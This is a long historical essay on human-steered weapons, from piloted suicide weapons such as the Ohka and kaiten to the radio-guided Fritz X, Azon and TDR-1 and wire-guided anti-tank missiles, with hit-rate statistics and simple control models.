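In October Werner Baumbach, a bomber pilot who opposed suicide attacks, took command of KG 200, the special-duties wing that included the volunteers. He shelved the Reichenberg in favour of the Mistel ("mistletoe"), a worn-out bomber packed with explosives and carrying a fighter on its back. The fighter pilot flew the pair to the target, aimed and released the bomber, and went home. An autopilot then held the bomber on course. The Luftwaffe also had bombs that an airman could steer by radio from his own aircraft.

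Against a fixed target, the Mistel made the piloted V-1 hard to justify. The Mistel pilot gave up control for the last few seconds, as a Reichenberg pilot would have done if he had baled out as planned, but the Mistel pilot was in a working fighter. The unguided last stretch was a weakness against a moving ship. The Luftwaffe used Mistels against ships off Normandy and later against bridges on the eastern front, with few results.

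In March 1945 Baumbach and Speer persuaded Hitler that suicide missions were not part of the German military tradition, and Baumbach disbanded the unit the same day. About 175 Reichenbergs existed by then, although sources differ on whether that figure includes the trainers.

### The piloted A9

Some histories also describe a piloted version of the A9, a winged development of the V-2. Wings would have extended the rocket's range by letting it glide after re-entering the atmosphere. They would also have made it steerable during its descent, unlike the V-2, so a pilot could have corrected its course.

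Nobody built a piloted V-2. The German rocket team launched two unpiloted V-2s fitted with wings in the winter of 1944–45. One failed soon after launch and the other lost a wing during its descent. The evidence for a piloted version consists of design studies and what Wernher von Braun, the team's technical director, and his colleagues told the Allies after surrendering, when they had good reason to impress possible employers. They described a very fast aircraft that would land on wheels, not a suicide weapon.

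There is much weaker evidence for the more dramatic account in popular books, in which the pilot crosses the Atlantic, steers by radio beacons on submarines and bales out near New York. Even the unmanned version had not survived a glide, so the piloted A9 is best treated as an idea on paper.

### The Ohka

Japan went much further. *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World War II*, Nicolai Timenes's 1970 Center for Naval Analyses study for the US Navy, traces the Ohka ("cherry blossom") to designs by a transport pilot, Ensign Ohta. The Ohka was a small wooden-winged aircraft with a 1,200-kilogram warhead. The Japanese navy began developing it in August 1944, two months before the first organised suicide attacks by ordinary aircraft. Timenes takes this as evidence that the suicide campaign was not a sudden improvisation.

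A twin-engined bomber, which the Americans called the Betty, carried the Ohka beneath its body. After release, the pilot glided towards the target, then fired three small rockets and dived. The Ohka could travel at most 30 kilometres from a height of 6,000 metres, so the slow, heavily loaded bomber had to come within that distance of the enemy fleet.

In a dive the Ohka could exceed 900 kilometres an hour, which made it hard to shoot down but also hard to steer. The radius of a turn is *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the sideways acceleration. At three times the acceleration of gravity, an aircraft flying at 480 kilometres an hour turns in a radius of about 600 metres, while one flying at 930 kilometres an hour needs about 2.3 kilometres. An Ohka pilot who lined up badly therefore had little chance of correcting the mistake.

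Most Ohka pilots never got that far. On the first raid, on 21 March 1945, 30 fighters escorted 18 Betty bombers, 16 of which carried Ohkas. Fifty American fighters met them 50 to 60 miles from the ships, about three times as far as an Ohka could glide, and shot down every bomber in a few minutes. No Ohka reached the fleet. A Betty normally had a crew of about seven, so the raid killed well over a hundred airmen besides the Ohka pilots.

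The Ohka's first success came on 12 April, when one hit the destroyer *Mannert L. Abele*, which an ordinary suicide aircraft had already stopped. The ship sank within five minutes. Japan built 755 Ohkas of this model, but American ships saw only 13 in flight. Four of those hit, or 31 per cent, and they sank one ship. About 74 Ohkas set out on operations, so the hit rate for all of them was about 5 per cent. The pilot's skill could make a difference only if the bomber carrying the Ohka got close enough to launch it, and usually it did not.

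### The kaiten

The kaiten was a large torpedo with a compartment for a pilot. A submarine carried several on deck and set the course of each before releasing it. The pilot came near the surface at close range, looked through a small periscope, corrected his course and dived for the final run. If he missed, he could turn round and try again, which no ordinary torpedo of the time could do.

Early designs let the pilot escape shortly before impact, but there is no record of anyone doing so. The navy dropped this option from later models, in which the pilot could not unlock the hatches from inside. A pilot who lost his target could set off the warhead himself.

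The kaiten achieved poor results. According to American records, they sank three vessels: an oil tanker at anchor, a small landing craft and the destroyer escort *Underhill*. Kaiten attacks killed 187 Americans. Japan lost 106 pilots (15 of them in training accidents), 846 men in eight submarines lost while carrying kaiten, and 156 maintenance and support staff. That is nearly six Japanese deaths for every American killed. Because the kaiten could not withstand deep water, the submarines carrying them had to stay shallower, where they were easier to find.

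Some Japanese sources claim many more successes, because submarine crews could judge an attack only by listening for an explosion. The explosion sounded the same whether the pilot hit his target or missed and then blew himself up.

In July 1945 the commander of the submarine I-58 sighted the cruiser *Indianapolis* and had two kaiten (piloted torpedoes) made ready. He then decided that the ship was too easy a target to use them on and fired six ordinary torpedoes. Three hit, and the cruiser sank quickly.

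### How often did kamikaze aircraft hit?

Most Japanese suicide pilots flew ordinary aircraft carrying bombs. The navy named its units kamikaze ("divine wind") after the typhoon that scattered a Mongol invasion fleet in 1281. Organised attacks began in the Philippines in October 1944 and peaked off Okinawa between April and June 1945.

Sources give different hit rates for suicide aircraft because they count different groups of aircraft. *Own and Enemy Successes*, a chapter of a wartime US Navy report, counts only aircraft that committed themselves to a dive on a ship. The postwar United States Strategic Bombing Survey, whose figures Timenes uses, counts every suicide aircraft that took off on a mission.

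| What is counted | Aircraft | Direct hits | Hits and damaging near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dives on ships, October 1944 to January 1945 | 312 | 121 (39%) | 174 (56%) |
| Sorties in the Philippines | 650 | Not given | 174 (27%) |
| Sorties off Okinawa | 1,900 | 182 (10%) | 279 (15%) |

The number 174 appears twice, so the survey probably took its number of successes in the Philippines from the navy's count. If so, the success rate for the same attacks is 56 per cent if we count only the aircraft that reached a ship, and 27 per cent if we include those that never did. The higher figure is a better measure of how well a pilot could steer in the last part of his flight, while the lower one better measures what Japan got for each aircraft it sent.

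Both kinds of count have problems. Gunners could not tell whether an aircraft they shot down at long range was a suicide attacker, so the navy had to estimate how many were. The survey's summary gives 474 hits from 2,550 aircraft, or 18.6 per cent, but its figures for the two campaigns add up to 453, including near misses. Timenes estimates from the numbers of Japanese dead that there were about 5,000 suicide sorties, roughly twice the survey's figure, which would cut the hit rate to about 9 per cent. Silverhawk Author's *Warplanes of Japan* quotes a US Air Force estimate that 14 per cent of about 2,800 attackers scored hits, with 34 ships sunk and some 4,900 sailors killed.

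### Was a suicide attack more effective than an ordinary one?

According to the navy's report, between October 1944 and January 1945 American ships fired at 1,092 aircraft that made ordinary attacks or merely harassed them. Those aircraft scored 23 hits, which is 2.1 per cent, although the report gives 1.2. Of an estimated 352 suicide aircraft that came within range, 121 hit, or 34 per cent. On this measure a suicide aircraft was 16 times as effective.

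But the ships' guns brought down only 156 of the ordinary aircraft, and the others could fly again. For each aircraft lost to gunfire, ordinary attackers scored 0.15 hits and suicide attackers 0.34, only a little over twice as many.

Including losses to American fighters changes the comparison again. Timenes estimates that fighters shot down about 45 per cent of the suicide aircraft in the Philippines before they reached the ships. If fighters shot down the same share of ordinary attackers, the Japanese lost roughly 1,050 aircraft in ordinary attacks for 23 hits and about 640 in suicide attacks for 121 hits. Suicide attacks therefore scored nearly nine times as many hits per aircraft lost. This rough figure falls within the range of 7 to 10 that Timenes gives for effectiveness per sortie.

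The Japanese argument for the tactic depended on the same point. A general who supervised the army's suicide bomb told American interrogators that aircraft should be used normally when the two sides were evenly matched, but that suicide attacks became more efficient once the enemy's strength was overwhelming, because the pilot would probably die anyway. Trained pilots who expected to return could achieve far more when they had control of the air. On 7 April 1945 American carrier aircraft, with almost no fighters opposing them, sank the battleship *Yamato*, a cruiser and four destroyers. They hit the battleship alone with 15 bombs and torpedoes, and lost seven aircraft.

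### What could the pilot do that an autopilot could not?

Timenes's study began with a suggestion that a missile with an "electronic brain" might behave much like a suicide pilot. In 1967 anti-ship missiles had sunk an Israeli destroyer, and the US Navy wanted to know whether its experience in 1945 could help. The comparison also separates what the pilot's judgement added from what any fast aircraft full of fuel and explosives would have done.

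A pilot's clearest contribution was recognising a ship and steering into it. A V-1 could hardly hit a particular district of London, but 21 of the 32 suicide pilots who dived on merchant ships in the navy's sample hit them. Those ships had few guns, so this hit rate shows what a pilot could do against weak defences.

Pilots could also follow a ship that turned, so manoeuvring did not reliably protect it. When large ships manoeuvred, 22 per cent of the attacking aircraft hit them, compared with 49 per cent when they held their course. Small ships turn more sharply, but 36 per cent of attackers hit them when they manoeuvred, compared with 26 per cent when they did not. Timenes suggests that turning spoiled the aim of the small ships' gunners.

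Some of the damage required no judgement. On 9 May 1945 an aircraft dived on the destroyer escort *Oberrender*, whose gunners hit it repeatedly and tore off a wing about 250 yards from the ship. By then the pilot could have had little control. The aircraft swerved but still struck a gun platform, and its bomb went through the deck and wrecked the ship beyond repair. Gunfire also no longer frightened attackers away, but an autopilot would have had the same advantage. The US Fleet's headquarters, in a statement quoted by the Naval History and Heritage Command, considered this loss of deterrence a major reason why suicide aircraft were difficult to defend against.

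The pilots were much less successful at choosing among targets. They had orders to attack aircraft carriers and to aim at the lifts that moved aircraft between decks. In the Philippines, 15 per cent of those who reached the fleet attacked carriers. Off Okinawa the share was only 3 to 5 per cent (the study's text and table differ). Destroyers received 37 per cent of the attacks. Many of these ships were on radar watch far from the main fleet, and an inexperienced pilot under attack by fighters often dived on the first sizeable ship he saw.

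Because the attackers nearly always came from the north, the U.S. Navy strung a line of destroyers across their path, well ahead of the carriers (U.S. Naval Institute, 1946). Some pilots circled within sight of the ships for 10 to 15 minutes while they regrouped and chose targets, which gave the defenders more time to launch fighters.

Part of the explanation is that the pilots in the special units had little training. They averaged only 30 to 50 hours in the air, and few could fly at night. Each suicide attack also lost a pilot and his experience, so the Japanese saved their better fighter pilots to escort the others. The escorts were supposed to report the results, but they were busy avoiding American fighters and greatly exaggerated the damage. As a result, Japanese commanders underestimated the fleet they still faced. The V-1 crews had similarly relied on false reports about where their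 missiles were landing.

A suicide pilot in an ordinary aircraft could turn back. On 21 October 1944 three aircraft set out on one of the first missions, two to crash into targets and one to escort them. One of the suicide pilots became separated and never returned. The other suicide pilot and the escort found no targets and flew home.

How many others returned is uncertain. Two Japanese naval officers who wrote histories of the campaign give different figures for the Philippines. Masatake Okumiya gives 179 returns from 447 suicide sorties, or 40 per cent, and Rikihei Inoguchi gives 43 from 421, about 10 per cent. Timenes prefers the lower figure because the higher one would leave too few aircraft to account for those that American fighters and guns destroyed. That inference is reasonable, but it is less certain than a record of individual flights would be. Inoguchi's total for the whole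 war, 1,086 naval aircraft returned out of 2,314, probably includes escorts.

An Ohka pilot could return only if his bomber turned back before releasing him, as happened to several crews in bad weather on 25 May. After release he could only choose where to crash.

### Whose judgement was it?

Vice Admiral Takijiro Onishi organised the first kamikaze units in the Philippines. By his own account, the Emperor responded to the first attacks by asking whether it had been necessary to go to this extreme, and then praised the pilots. Onishi concluded that the navy must redouble its efforts to relieve the Emperor's concern. Military History Now's *The Kamikaze War* (2024) suggests that Onishi may at first have meant the attacks only to support the defence of the Philippines, and that the idea seemed proven when a single aircraft sank the carrier *St. Lo*. Timenes doubts that the plan was ever so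 limited, since Onishi had held a senior post in aircraft production while the Ohka was being developed.

The evidence conflicts on whether the pilots were volunteers. A deputy chief at Imperial General Headquarters said in 1945 that there had been no shortage of volunteers. Another Japanese officer, Yokoi, called the attacks of October 1944 completely voluntary but distinguished them from those that followed an order of early 1945 telling all the armed forces to emphasise suicide tactics. He thought that order outrageous. Military History Now describes it as an order to conscript suicide attackers.

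The distinction between willing pioneers and later conscripts is probably too simple. Timenes writes that the first pilots apparently came from one of the better squadrons, whose members had been selected for the task. One trainee recalled practising suicide dives at the control tower as part of the ordinary fighter course. Pilots in such a service could not freely refuse when a commander asked for volunteers.

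The postwar survey concluded that the pilots were reluctant by the end. One pilot, saved by the surrender, said he had been "saddened to tears at receiving the death sentence", and added that it was unmanly to say so. Timenes found no sign of large-scale refusals to fly, but that doesn't show that the pilots were willing, because men ashamed to admit sadness are unlikely to refuse an order.

Once in the air, a kamikaze pilot had more control over his weapon than anyone had over a V-1. He could choose another ship, correct his dive and sometimes go home. But his commanders had already decided that he should die in the attack, and if he returned because he had found no target, they could send him out again.

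## How were bombs and missiles steered by radio in the Second World War?

A pilot inside the weapon could see the target and steer towards it, but he died in the attack. Radio let a person guide the weapon by eye and hand from another aircraft. German bombers first used radio-steered weapons in July 1943. In 1944 American crews used two in combat, a bomb that they could steer only left and right and a drone that carried a television camera.

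### Keeping the flare over the ship

Bombers had trouble hitting ships from a safe height. A bomb dropped from 5,500 metres takes at least 33 seconds to reach the sea, and a ship moving at 20 knots travels about 340 metres in that time, more than the length of any battleship. Crews who flew lower hit more often but had to face the ship's guns. If they could correct the bomb's path as it fell, they could attack from a safe height.

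Germany built two weapons for this. Cox (2018), in *Fritz X*, a history written for the US Navy, describes the Fritz X as a bomb of nearly 1.4 tonnes for use against armoured ships. The crew dropped it from about 5,500 metres, up to five kilometres from the target, and it could go through more than 12 centimetres of armour. The Henschel Hs 293, for smaller and unarmoured ships, had short wings and a rocket engine and glided to its target. Both used the same radio control system, and the method was simple:

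1. The bombardier aimed in the ordinary way and released the weapon.
2. A flare in its tail, or a lamp at night, showed him where it was.
3. He looked at the flare and the ship together. If the flare appeared to the left of the ship, he moved a small joystick to the right.
4. A transmitter in the bomber sent the order, a receiver in the weapon moved its control surfaces, and the weapon shifted to the right.
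5. He looked again and corrected again until it hit something.

When the bombardier sees the weapon's flare covering the ship, the flare is on the straight line between his eye and the ship. If he can hold it on that line all the way down, the weapon must reach the ship. He doesn't need to know the distance to either, so the system needed no radar or computer.

While a radio-guided bomb was in flight, the bombardier had to see both the bomb and the ship, the radio had to keep working, and the bomber had to fly straight and level. At 400 kilometres an hour, the bomber covered almost four kilometres on a predictable course in sight of the enemy. If the pilot turned to avoid gunfire or a fighter, the bombardier's line of sight to the ship moved, and he could lose sight of the bomb's flare.

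### September 1943

The first guided attacks, on ports in Sicily in July 1943, had little success, Cox writes. On 25 August, according to the National WWII Museum, Hs 293s hit two British escort ships in the Bay of Biscay, but the warheads failed to explode. Two days later, another Hs 293 sank the escort *Egret*.

The Fritz X had its greatest success on 9 September. Italy had just announced an armistice with the Allies, and its battle fleet was sailing to Allied ports. The Italian gunners held their fire at first because they mistook the distant German aircraft for the air cover the Allies had promised. Defense Media Network's *The Sinking of the Battleship Roma* describes how the aircraft released the first bombs at an angle that made no sense for an ordinary attack, and the bombs fell far from any ship. The Italians wondered whether the German crews were trying to hit them at all.

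Six bombers then made the main attack. One bomb landed close enough to the battleship *Italia* to jam her rudder. At about 15:45 another went through the flagship *Roma* and exploded under her keel, which flooded boiler rooms and slowed her. Seven minutes later a second hit set off a magazine. The *Roma* had capsized and broken in two by 16:15, and 1,393 men died, including the fleet's commander. The ship's guns had fired at the bombers but could not reach them.

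It is uncertain how many bombs this took. War History Online's *The Italian Navy's Flagship Was Taken Out*, a popular account, says that each of the six bombers carried one Fritz X. Two hits and a damaging near miss from six bombs would be remarkable, but counting the bombs that fell wide earlier would lower the hit rate. The Naval Historical Society of Australia also reports a later hit on the *Italia*'s bow and says that the Germans stopped attacking only because they had run out of missiles.

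Two days later the same unit attacked the Allied invasion fleet off Salerno, in southern Italy, where many ships were at anchor or moving slowly. A Fritz X went through a gun turret of the American cruiser *Savannah* and exploded deep inside her. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 021*, her crew relit the boilers and she reached Malta under her own power. The Germans mixed ordinary bombing raids with the guided attacks so that gunners and fighter pilots would concentrate on the aircraft coming straight at the ships and ignore those high overhead, according to the Naval Historical Review (1980). The plan seems to have worked. On 14 and 15 September the unit hit two cargo ships, sinking one and setting fire to the other.

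### How the Allies broke the loop

The weapon depended on a clear view, a working radio link and a steady bomber, and the Allies attacked all three.

The bombardier's view of the target was the easiest part of the system to disrupt. Ships made smoke to hide themselves, and Cox writes that this worked very well. Cloud and darkness also hid them.

Jamming took longer. A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out the control signal or imitates it. The ship under attack has an advantage because a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. When a bomb is five kilometres from its bomber and one kilometre from the ship, a jammer on the ship with the same power as the bomber's transmitter is 25 times as strong at the bomb's receiver. The bombardier's control is therefore most vulnerable at the end of the flight, when he most needs it.

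But a jammer has to transmit on the right frequency. *German Guided Bombs Part 4*, on the naval history website Naval Gazing, describes how the Allies wrongly concluded that the German system worked somewhere between 10 and 35 megahertz. It used 48 to 50, so the first American jammers had no effect. The Allies recovered parts from two Hs 293s that failed to explode in a Corsican harbour, and in late November 1943 they recorded the control signals during an attack on a convoy. By December a few escort ships had jammers for the right band.

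These jammers also needed skilled operators. While the bomb was falling, someone on the ship had to find its exact frequency and tune the jammer to it, taking care not to pick the same bomb as another ship. The British tried to avoid this search by transmitting on 47 and 50 megahertz at once. The German receiver converted every incoming signal to 3 megahertz before decoding it, so they hoped the two transmissions would create a false 3-megahertz signal inside every receiver, whichever frequency the bomber was using. The Americans designed a transmitter that detected the control signal, tuned itself to it and sent false orders to steer the bomb into the sea. More than 100 ships carried jamming equipment of some kind at the Normandy landings in June 1944.

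The effect of the jamming is hard to measure. Martin Bollinger, whose book *Warriors and Wizards* is the most detailed study of the campaign, believes that the early jammers were useless but that those used in June 1944 gave some protection. Off Anzio, between the two periods, the jamming ships may have helped more by warning of raids than by stopping bombs. Cox writes that the Germans quickly took steps against the jammers, whereas Isegoria's *The Nazi Smart Bombs* (2014), a blog post that reproduces an article on Bollinger's findings, reports that they never really addressed the possibility of jamming. One reason may be that in September 1943 Spitfires shot down the only aircraft fitted to listen for it.

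Bollinger considers fighters by far the most important defence. Their pilots did not need to understand the weapon. A bomber that had to fly straight for half a minute was an easy target, and *Seeking Guidance*, on a Monash University website, notes that carrying the weapons outside the aircraft made the bombers even more cumbersome. Fighters also drove the Germans to attack at dusk or at night, when it was harder to see the ship. The Allies also bombed the airfields.

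### How often did the German weapons hit?

Bollinger counts 903 sorties carrying about 1,200 guided weapons. Crews launched only about 700, because many aircraft turned back or met fighters before they could launch. About a third of those launched malfunctioned, leaving roughly 470 that responded to their operators' commands. At most 51 of these hit a ship or exploded close enough to damage it.

| Out of | Number | Share that hit or did damage (at most) |
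|---|---|---|
| Weapons carried | About 1,200 | 4% |
| Weapons launched | About 700 | 7% |
| Weapons that responded to control | About 470 | 11% |

Half the weapons had hit in operational testing, and the Luftwaffe believed it was doing as well in combat. A Luftwaffe report on one bomber wing, KG 100, quoted in the online forum thread *German guided bombs*, lists 319 weapons dropped, of which 215 worked and 49.3 per cent hit. The share that worked, about two thirds, matches Bollinger's. But a hit rate of 49.3 per cent among the 215 would mean 106 hits for a single wing, twice Bollinger's maximum for the whole campaign. Crews were looking down through smoke and splashes, often in poor light, and probably counted near misses and other aircraft's bombs as their own hits.

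Bollinger also says that it was virtually impossible to hit a ship that was moving faster than 20 knots and could fire back, and that almost all the victims were slow or defenceless. The worst Allied loss, on 26 November 1943, fits this description. Bombers launched 42 Hs 293s at a convoy off Algeria, and the only one that hit sank the troopship *Rohna*, killing more than 1,000 American servicemen.

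Bollinger's count of 17 to 24 ships sunk is uncertain because the Germans attacked with ordinary bombs and torpedoes at the same time, and Allied censors sometimes blamed those weapons for the damage. The bomber losses are clearer. The Germans lost 112 bombers before they could launch and 21 on the way home, together almost 15 per cent of sorties. At that rate, a crew had about one chance in five of surviving ten missions.

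### Azon, the bomb that steered only sideways

The US Army Air Forces wanted a bomb that a bombardier could steer in every direction, but in 1943 they settled for one he could steer only left or right in order to have it sooner. The result was Azon, short for "azimuth only", an ordinary 1,000-pound (450-kilogram) bomb with a new tail that held a radio receiver, gyroscopes to stop it rolling, movable rudders and a very bright flare. Gordon recounts in *A Case History of Azon, An Azimuth Guided Bomb* that the engineers had also tried television in July 1942 but abandoned it because the picture was poor and the field of view too narrow.

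Anthony, Walker and DeSocio (1964), in *The Accuracy of the AZON Guided Bomb as Affected by Battle Conditions*, a study for the US Army, explain why steering a bomb sideways was much easier than correcting its range. To correct a bomb that will fall short or long, the bombardier has to know when it will reach the ground. To correct it sideways, he only needs a line on the ground that leads to the target, such as a railway track. His eye and the track define a flat surface, like a sheet of card tilted towards him from the rails. As long as the flare seems to move along the track, the bomb is in that surface and must land somewhere on the rails.

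Each movement of the rudder slowed an Azon bomb, so it fell short by an amount that no one could work out beforehand. On the proving ground, ordinary bombs missed by an average of 57 metres sideways and 52 metres in range. Azon reduced the sideways error to 10 metres but increased the range error to 66. It therefore suited only long, narrow targets in line with the bomber's approach, above all railway bridges.

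Crews in Italy used Azon badly. On 13 May 1944 four Azon bombers attacked the Avisio Viaduct, which carried the railway from the Brenner Pass. The viaduct was curved, and the bombers' approach gave them no straight track to follow. Each bomber dropped its Azons in a cluster and sent them all the same commands, so at most one bomb in each cluster could be on the right line. Anthony and colleagues studied a film of the raid and concluded that at least two of the four bombardiers, and possibly all of them, made no attempt to guide their bombs. They attributed the one clear Azon hit to luck.

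Their preferred explanation, which they call speculation, is that the bombardiers gave a burst of control early in the fall and then let the pilot take evasive action. German guns lined the gorge, fighters were attacking, and the crews resented having to fly steadily for 30 seconds longer than everyone else. Over the whole period in Italy, Azons missed sideways by an average of 184 metres, not much better than the 220 to 240 metres for ordinary bombs. Their range errors were much worse.

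In north-west Europe, the bombers flew 13 missions between May and September 1944, and on five of them they dropped nothing because of cloud or bad weather. The Eighth Air Force concluded that the weapon worked but that ordinary formation bombing could do every task it had given the squadron.

Azon did well only in Burma. The Japanese had few heavy guns there, the weather was clearer, and the crews bombed from about 9,000 feet (2,700 metres) instead of the 20,000 feet or more that Gordon gives for Europe. On the first mission, against a railway bridge with a straight approach, three of the nine bombs hit. Between late December 1944 and early March 1945 the group dropped 459 Azons and destroyed 27 bridges.

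Some of this success would have come without guidance. In the missions that Anthony and colleagues tabulate, the group needed about 7 Azons for each hit but only about 12 ordinary bombs, far fewer than usual. The other squadrons had begun competing with the Azon crews. The weak defences that let Azon operators steer properly also let some of these squadrons attack from as low as 300 metres, close enough not to need guidance.

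### A television camera in the nose

With the Fritz X and Azon, the operator watched the weapon from behind. The US Navy's TDR-1, a twin-engined drone made of pressed wood over a steel frame, had a television camera in its nose that showed the operator the view ahead. Naval History and Heritage Command's *TDR-1 Edna III* describes how a ground crew launched the drone, the pilot of an Avenger torpedo bomber took over by radio and flew alongside, and an operator in the Avenger's rear cockpit then guided it to the target while watching a five-inch (13-centimetre) screen.

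David Hambling writes in *Swarm Troopers*, extracted on Isegoria, that the Avenger could be up to eight miles (13 kilometres) away and that the operator had a joystick and a telephone dial. Dialling particular numbers changed the drone's height or released its weapons. Hambling writes that the picture gave the operator a real sense of being in the drone.

A special unit took the TDR-1 to the Solomon Islands in 1944. In a demonstration in July, three of four drones hit a beached Japanese freighter. Air & Space magazine's *The First Drone Strike* describes the first combat attack, on 27 September, against an anti-aircraft battery on another beached ship. One drone was lost at sea, one crashed 30 yards away without exploding, one probably hit the ship's side, and one flew through the gunfire and struck the middle of the target.

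Sources disagree on how many of the drones hit their targets. Air & Space magazine counts 46 drones, of which 15 never reached the target and perhaps half of the rest hit it or did damage. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* gives 18 hits from 46, while Naval History and Heritage Command gives 31 from 50. The figure of 31 may be the number of drones that reached their targets, since 46 minus 15 is 31. Eighteen hits would be 39 per cent of the drones sent, a far better rate than the German weapons achieved, but the drones attacked gun positions, bridges, a lighthouse and ships aground, none of which could take evasive action.

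No American died in these attacks, but the navy had ended the programme before they began. The *Directory* cites delays, mediocre test results and the success of ordinary weapons in the Pacific, and Air & Space magazine adds military politics and scepticism about the technology. The navy judged that the drone could attack precisely if the target was big and distinct enough to show up on the screen.

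### Aphrodite and the I-Go

The US Army Air Forces tried something similar in Europe with worn-out heavy bombers. In Project Aphrodite, and a parallel navy project called Anvil, crews stripped the aircraft and packed each with about ten tonnes of explosives to use against large concrete structures, including V-weapon sites in northern France. The loaded aircraft were too heavy to take off by radio control, so a pilot and an engineer took off, handed control to a second aircraft, armed the explosives and parachuted out over England. According to the Early Television Museum, engineers cut the roof off at least one bomber to make it easier to bail out.

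The projects achieved almost nothing. Taking off was dangerous, and in August 1944 Joseph Kennedy, elder brother of the future president, and his fellow crewman died when their aircraft blew up before they could jump. Once the crew had left, an old bomber was hard to control through a simple radio link, and some crashed. Others flew low and slowly, which exposed them to anti-aircraft guns. Any that got through had to hit a thick concrete building almost exactly, steered by an operator who relied on a poor television picture or on what he could see from the controlling aircraft. Allied troops captured the V-weapon sites in France within weeks.

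Japan's army developed a family of rocket-powered missiles called I-Go. Much like the Hs 293, they were to be steered by radio by an operator in the launching aircraft. Mitsubishi built a larger type and Kawasaki a smaller one. Tests began in 1944, and by most accounts one missile went off course and hit an inn at the seaside resort of Atami. The war ended before the army used any of them in combat.

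### What the operator lost and gained

A person aboard a weapon sees the target grow as he approaches. A battleship 240 metres long looks about five times as wide as the full moon at 5.5 kilometres, and ten times wider than that at 550 metres. A Fritz X bombardier had only the distant view, however close his bomb came to the ship, and he had to judge small errors from the position of a bright flare that could hide the ship. A television camera in the weapon let its operator see the target grow, but only in a small, coarse, green picture that showed nothing to either side. A kamikaze pilot could look around and choose another ship, while the TDR-1's operator could do so only if one appeared on his screen.

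Steering by radio was meant to let the operator survive, and the Americans who flew the TDR-1 all did. The German crews got much less protection. They lost 133 bombers, at least 2.6 for each hit or damaging near miss. If each bomber carried four men, about ten airmen went down for every success, although some of them will have survived. By American figures, Japan sent about four suicide aircraft for each success in the Philippines and seven off Okinawa, most of them with one man aboard. Steering from a distance protected a German bombardier from the ship's guns but not from the fighters above it, and by late 1943 the Allies controlled the air. The TDR-1's operators worked in areas where their own side controlled the air.

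The radio link also let the enemy interfere with the steering in a way that was impossible with a pilot in the cockpit. The American transmitter for sending false orders would have let the Americans use the bomb's controls against the man who launched it. The same danger later led the Strategic Air Command to reject destruct systems for its missiles. Jamming became a central problem again for drone pilots in Ukraine.

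## How well does a person steer a missile from a distance?

German bombardiers missed because of smoke, fighters and jamming, but also because a person reacts late and often corrects too much, even with a clear view and a working radio. Engineers and psychologists began measuring these limits during the Second World War, mostly to help gunners and pilots, but their results apply to anyone who steers a missile by hand.

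### The operator as part of the machine

In 1939 a group of psychologists at Cambridge University began to study the design of aircraft and tank equipment. Kenneth Craik, Margaret Vince and W. E. Hick were among the members who studied how a machine's design affects a person's control of it, according to a history by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

Craik's papers appeared in 1947 and 1948, after his death. He treated the operator as an engineer would a motor or an amplifier, as something that receives an error and produces a correction. He concluded that people steer by making separate small corrections, about two a second, rather than smoothly. Arnold Tustin, a British electrical engineer, published measurements in 1947 of how people moved a handle to keep a power-driven gun on a moving target. The speed of the handle depended on the size of the error and how fast the error was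 changing, after a short delay while signals travelled through the nerves.

A later model reduced the operator to two numbers. Gerisch (2013), in *Model of the Control Error in Manual Tracking*, describes how the American researchers Duane McRuer and Ezra Krendel, whose model dates from 1957, used it to design aircraft controls. In its simplest form:

*c*(*t*) = *k* × *e*(*t* − *T*)

Here *e* is the error, such as the distance between a missile and the line to its target, and *c* is the speed at which the operator moves the missile back towards that line. *k* measures how strongly he reacts, and *T* is the delay, so the correction at any moment depends on the error a time *T* earlier.

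Suppose a missile is 10 metres to the left of the line, the delay is half a second, and the operator orders 2 metres per second of sideways movement for every metre of error. The missile moves right at 20 metres per second and reaches the line half a second later. The operator is still responding to its earlier position, 10 metres to the left, so the missile swings 5 metres past the line. After that the swings die away. If he reacts twice as strongly, the missile swings 15 metres past the line, and each swing is bigger than the last.

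In this model the swings grow if *k* × *T* is more than about 1.57, and the missile never crosses the line if *k* × *T* is below about 0.37. An operator with a longer delay therefore has to correct more gently, which makes the missile lag further behind a moving target. Against a tank crossing his view at 12 miles (19 kilometres) an hour, an operator with a half-second delay who corrects gently enough to avoid any overshoot will miss, because the missile will stay about 7 metres behind his aim point, which is about the length of a tank.

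Good operators avoid overshooting by anticipating. Tustin's subjects did this by responding to how the error was changing as well as to its size, and practice improves the skill. A trained gunner sees the missile approaching the line of sight and starts to straighten it before it arrives.

### What half a second costs

The delay in steering a real weapon includes the operator's reaction time, any time needed to send the camera's picture over a link, and the time the weapon takes to move its fins and turn. A weapon closing at 250 metres per second with half a second between picture and response will fly 125 metres before the correction begins, so nothing the operator sees in the last 125 metres can affect its course.

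He also has little influence just before that. If the weapon can accelerate sideways at *a*, is flying at speed *v* and is a distance *R* from the target, the farthest it can shift its point of impact is roughly:

*d* = ½*a* × (*R*/*v* − *T*)²

With a sideways acceleration of three times gravity, this weapon can shift its point of impact by about 180 metres if the operator notices the error a kilometre from the target, and by about 33 metres if he notices it at 500 metres. At 250 metres, one second from impact, he can shift it by less than 4 metres.

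A slower missile gives the operator more time, but it also gives the target more time to hide or shoot back. Designers of the first anti-tank missiles accepted this disadvantage because a person had to fly the missile all the way.

### Steering by hand: the Sagger

The best known of these missiles was the Soviet Sagger, which Egyptian and Syrian troops used against Israeli tanks in October 1973. TRADOC's *Soviet ATGM's* (1975), a US Army training command bulletin on anti-tank guided missiles, gives its effective range as 500 to 3,000 metres and its flight time to maximum range as 27 seconds. The missile trailed a thin wire that carried the gunner's steering commands. He watched the missile and the tank together through an eight-power periscope and steered the missile onto the tank with a small stick, much as the Fritz X bombardier had done by radio. Engineers call this manual command to line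 of sight.

The gunner could sit up to 15 metres from a portable launcher, so he first had to find the missile and bring it into his line of sight. TRADOC and FAS, an American scientists' organisation, say that he could gain control of it only after it had flown 500 to 800 metres. At the missile's average speed of 120 metres per second, that took four to seven seconds. In combat most gunners could probably hit only targets beyond 1,000 metres.

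Learning to steer a missile from a distance took a great deal of practice. TRADOC reports that Soviet-trained gunners fired 2,300 simulated shots to qualify and another 50 to 60 a week to keep up the skill. During the war, the Egyptians put simulators in vans just behind the front and made each gunner fire 20 to 30 shots a day on them.

In American tests, one Sagger shot had a better than 60 per cent chance of destroying a stationary, fully exposed tank at 1,000 to 3,000 metres. At 1,500 metres the chance was 61 per cent, but it fell to 31 per cent when the ground hid the tank's hull. TRADOC warned that the technical data came from ideal conditions.

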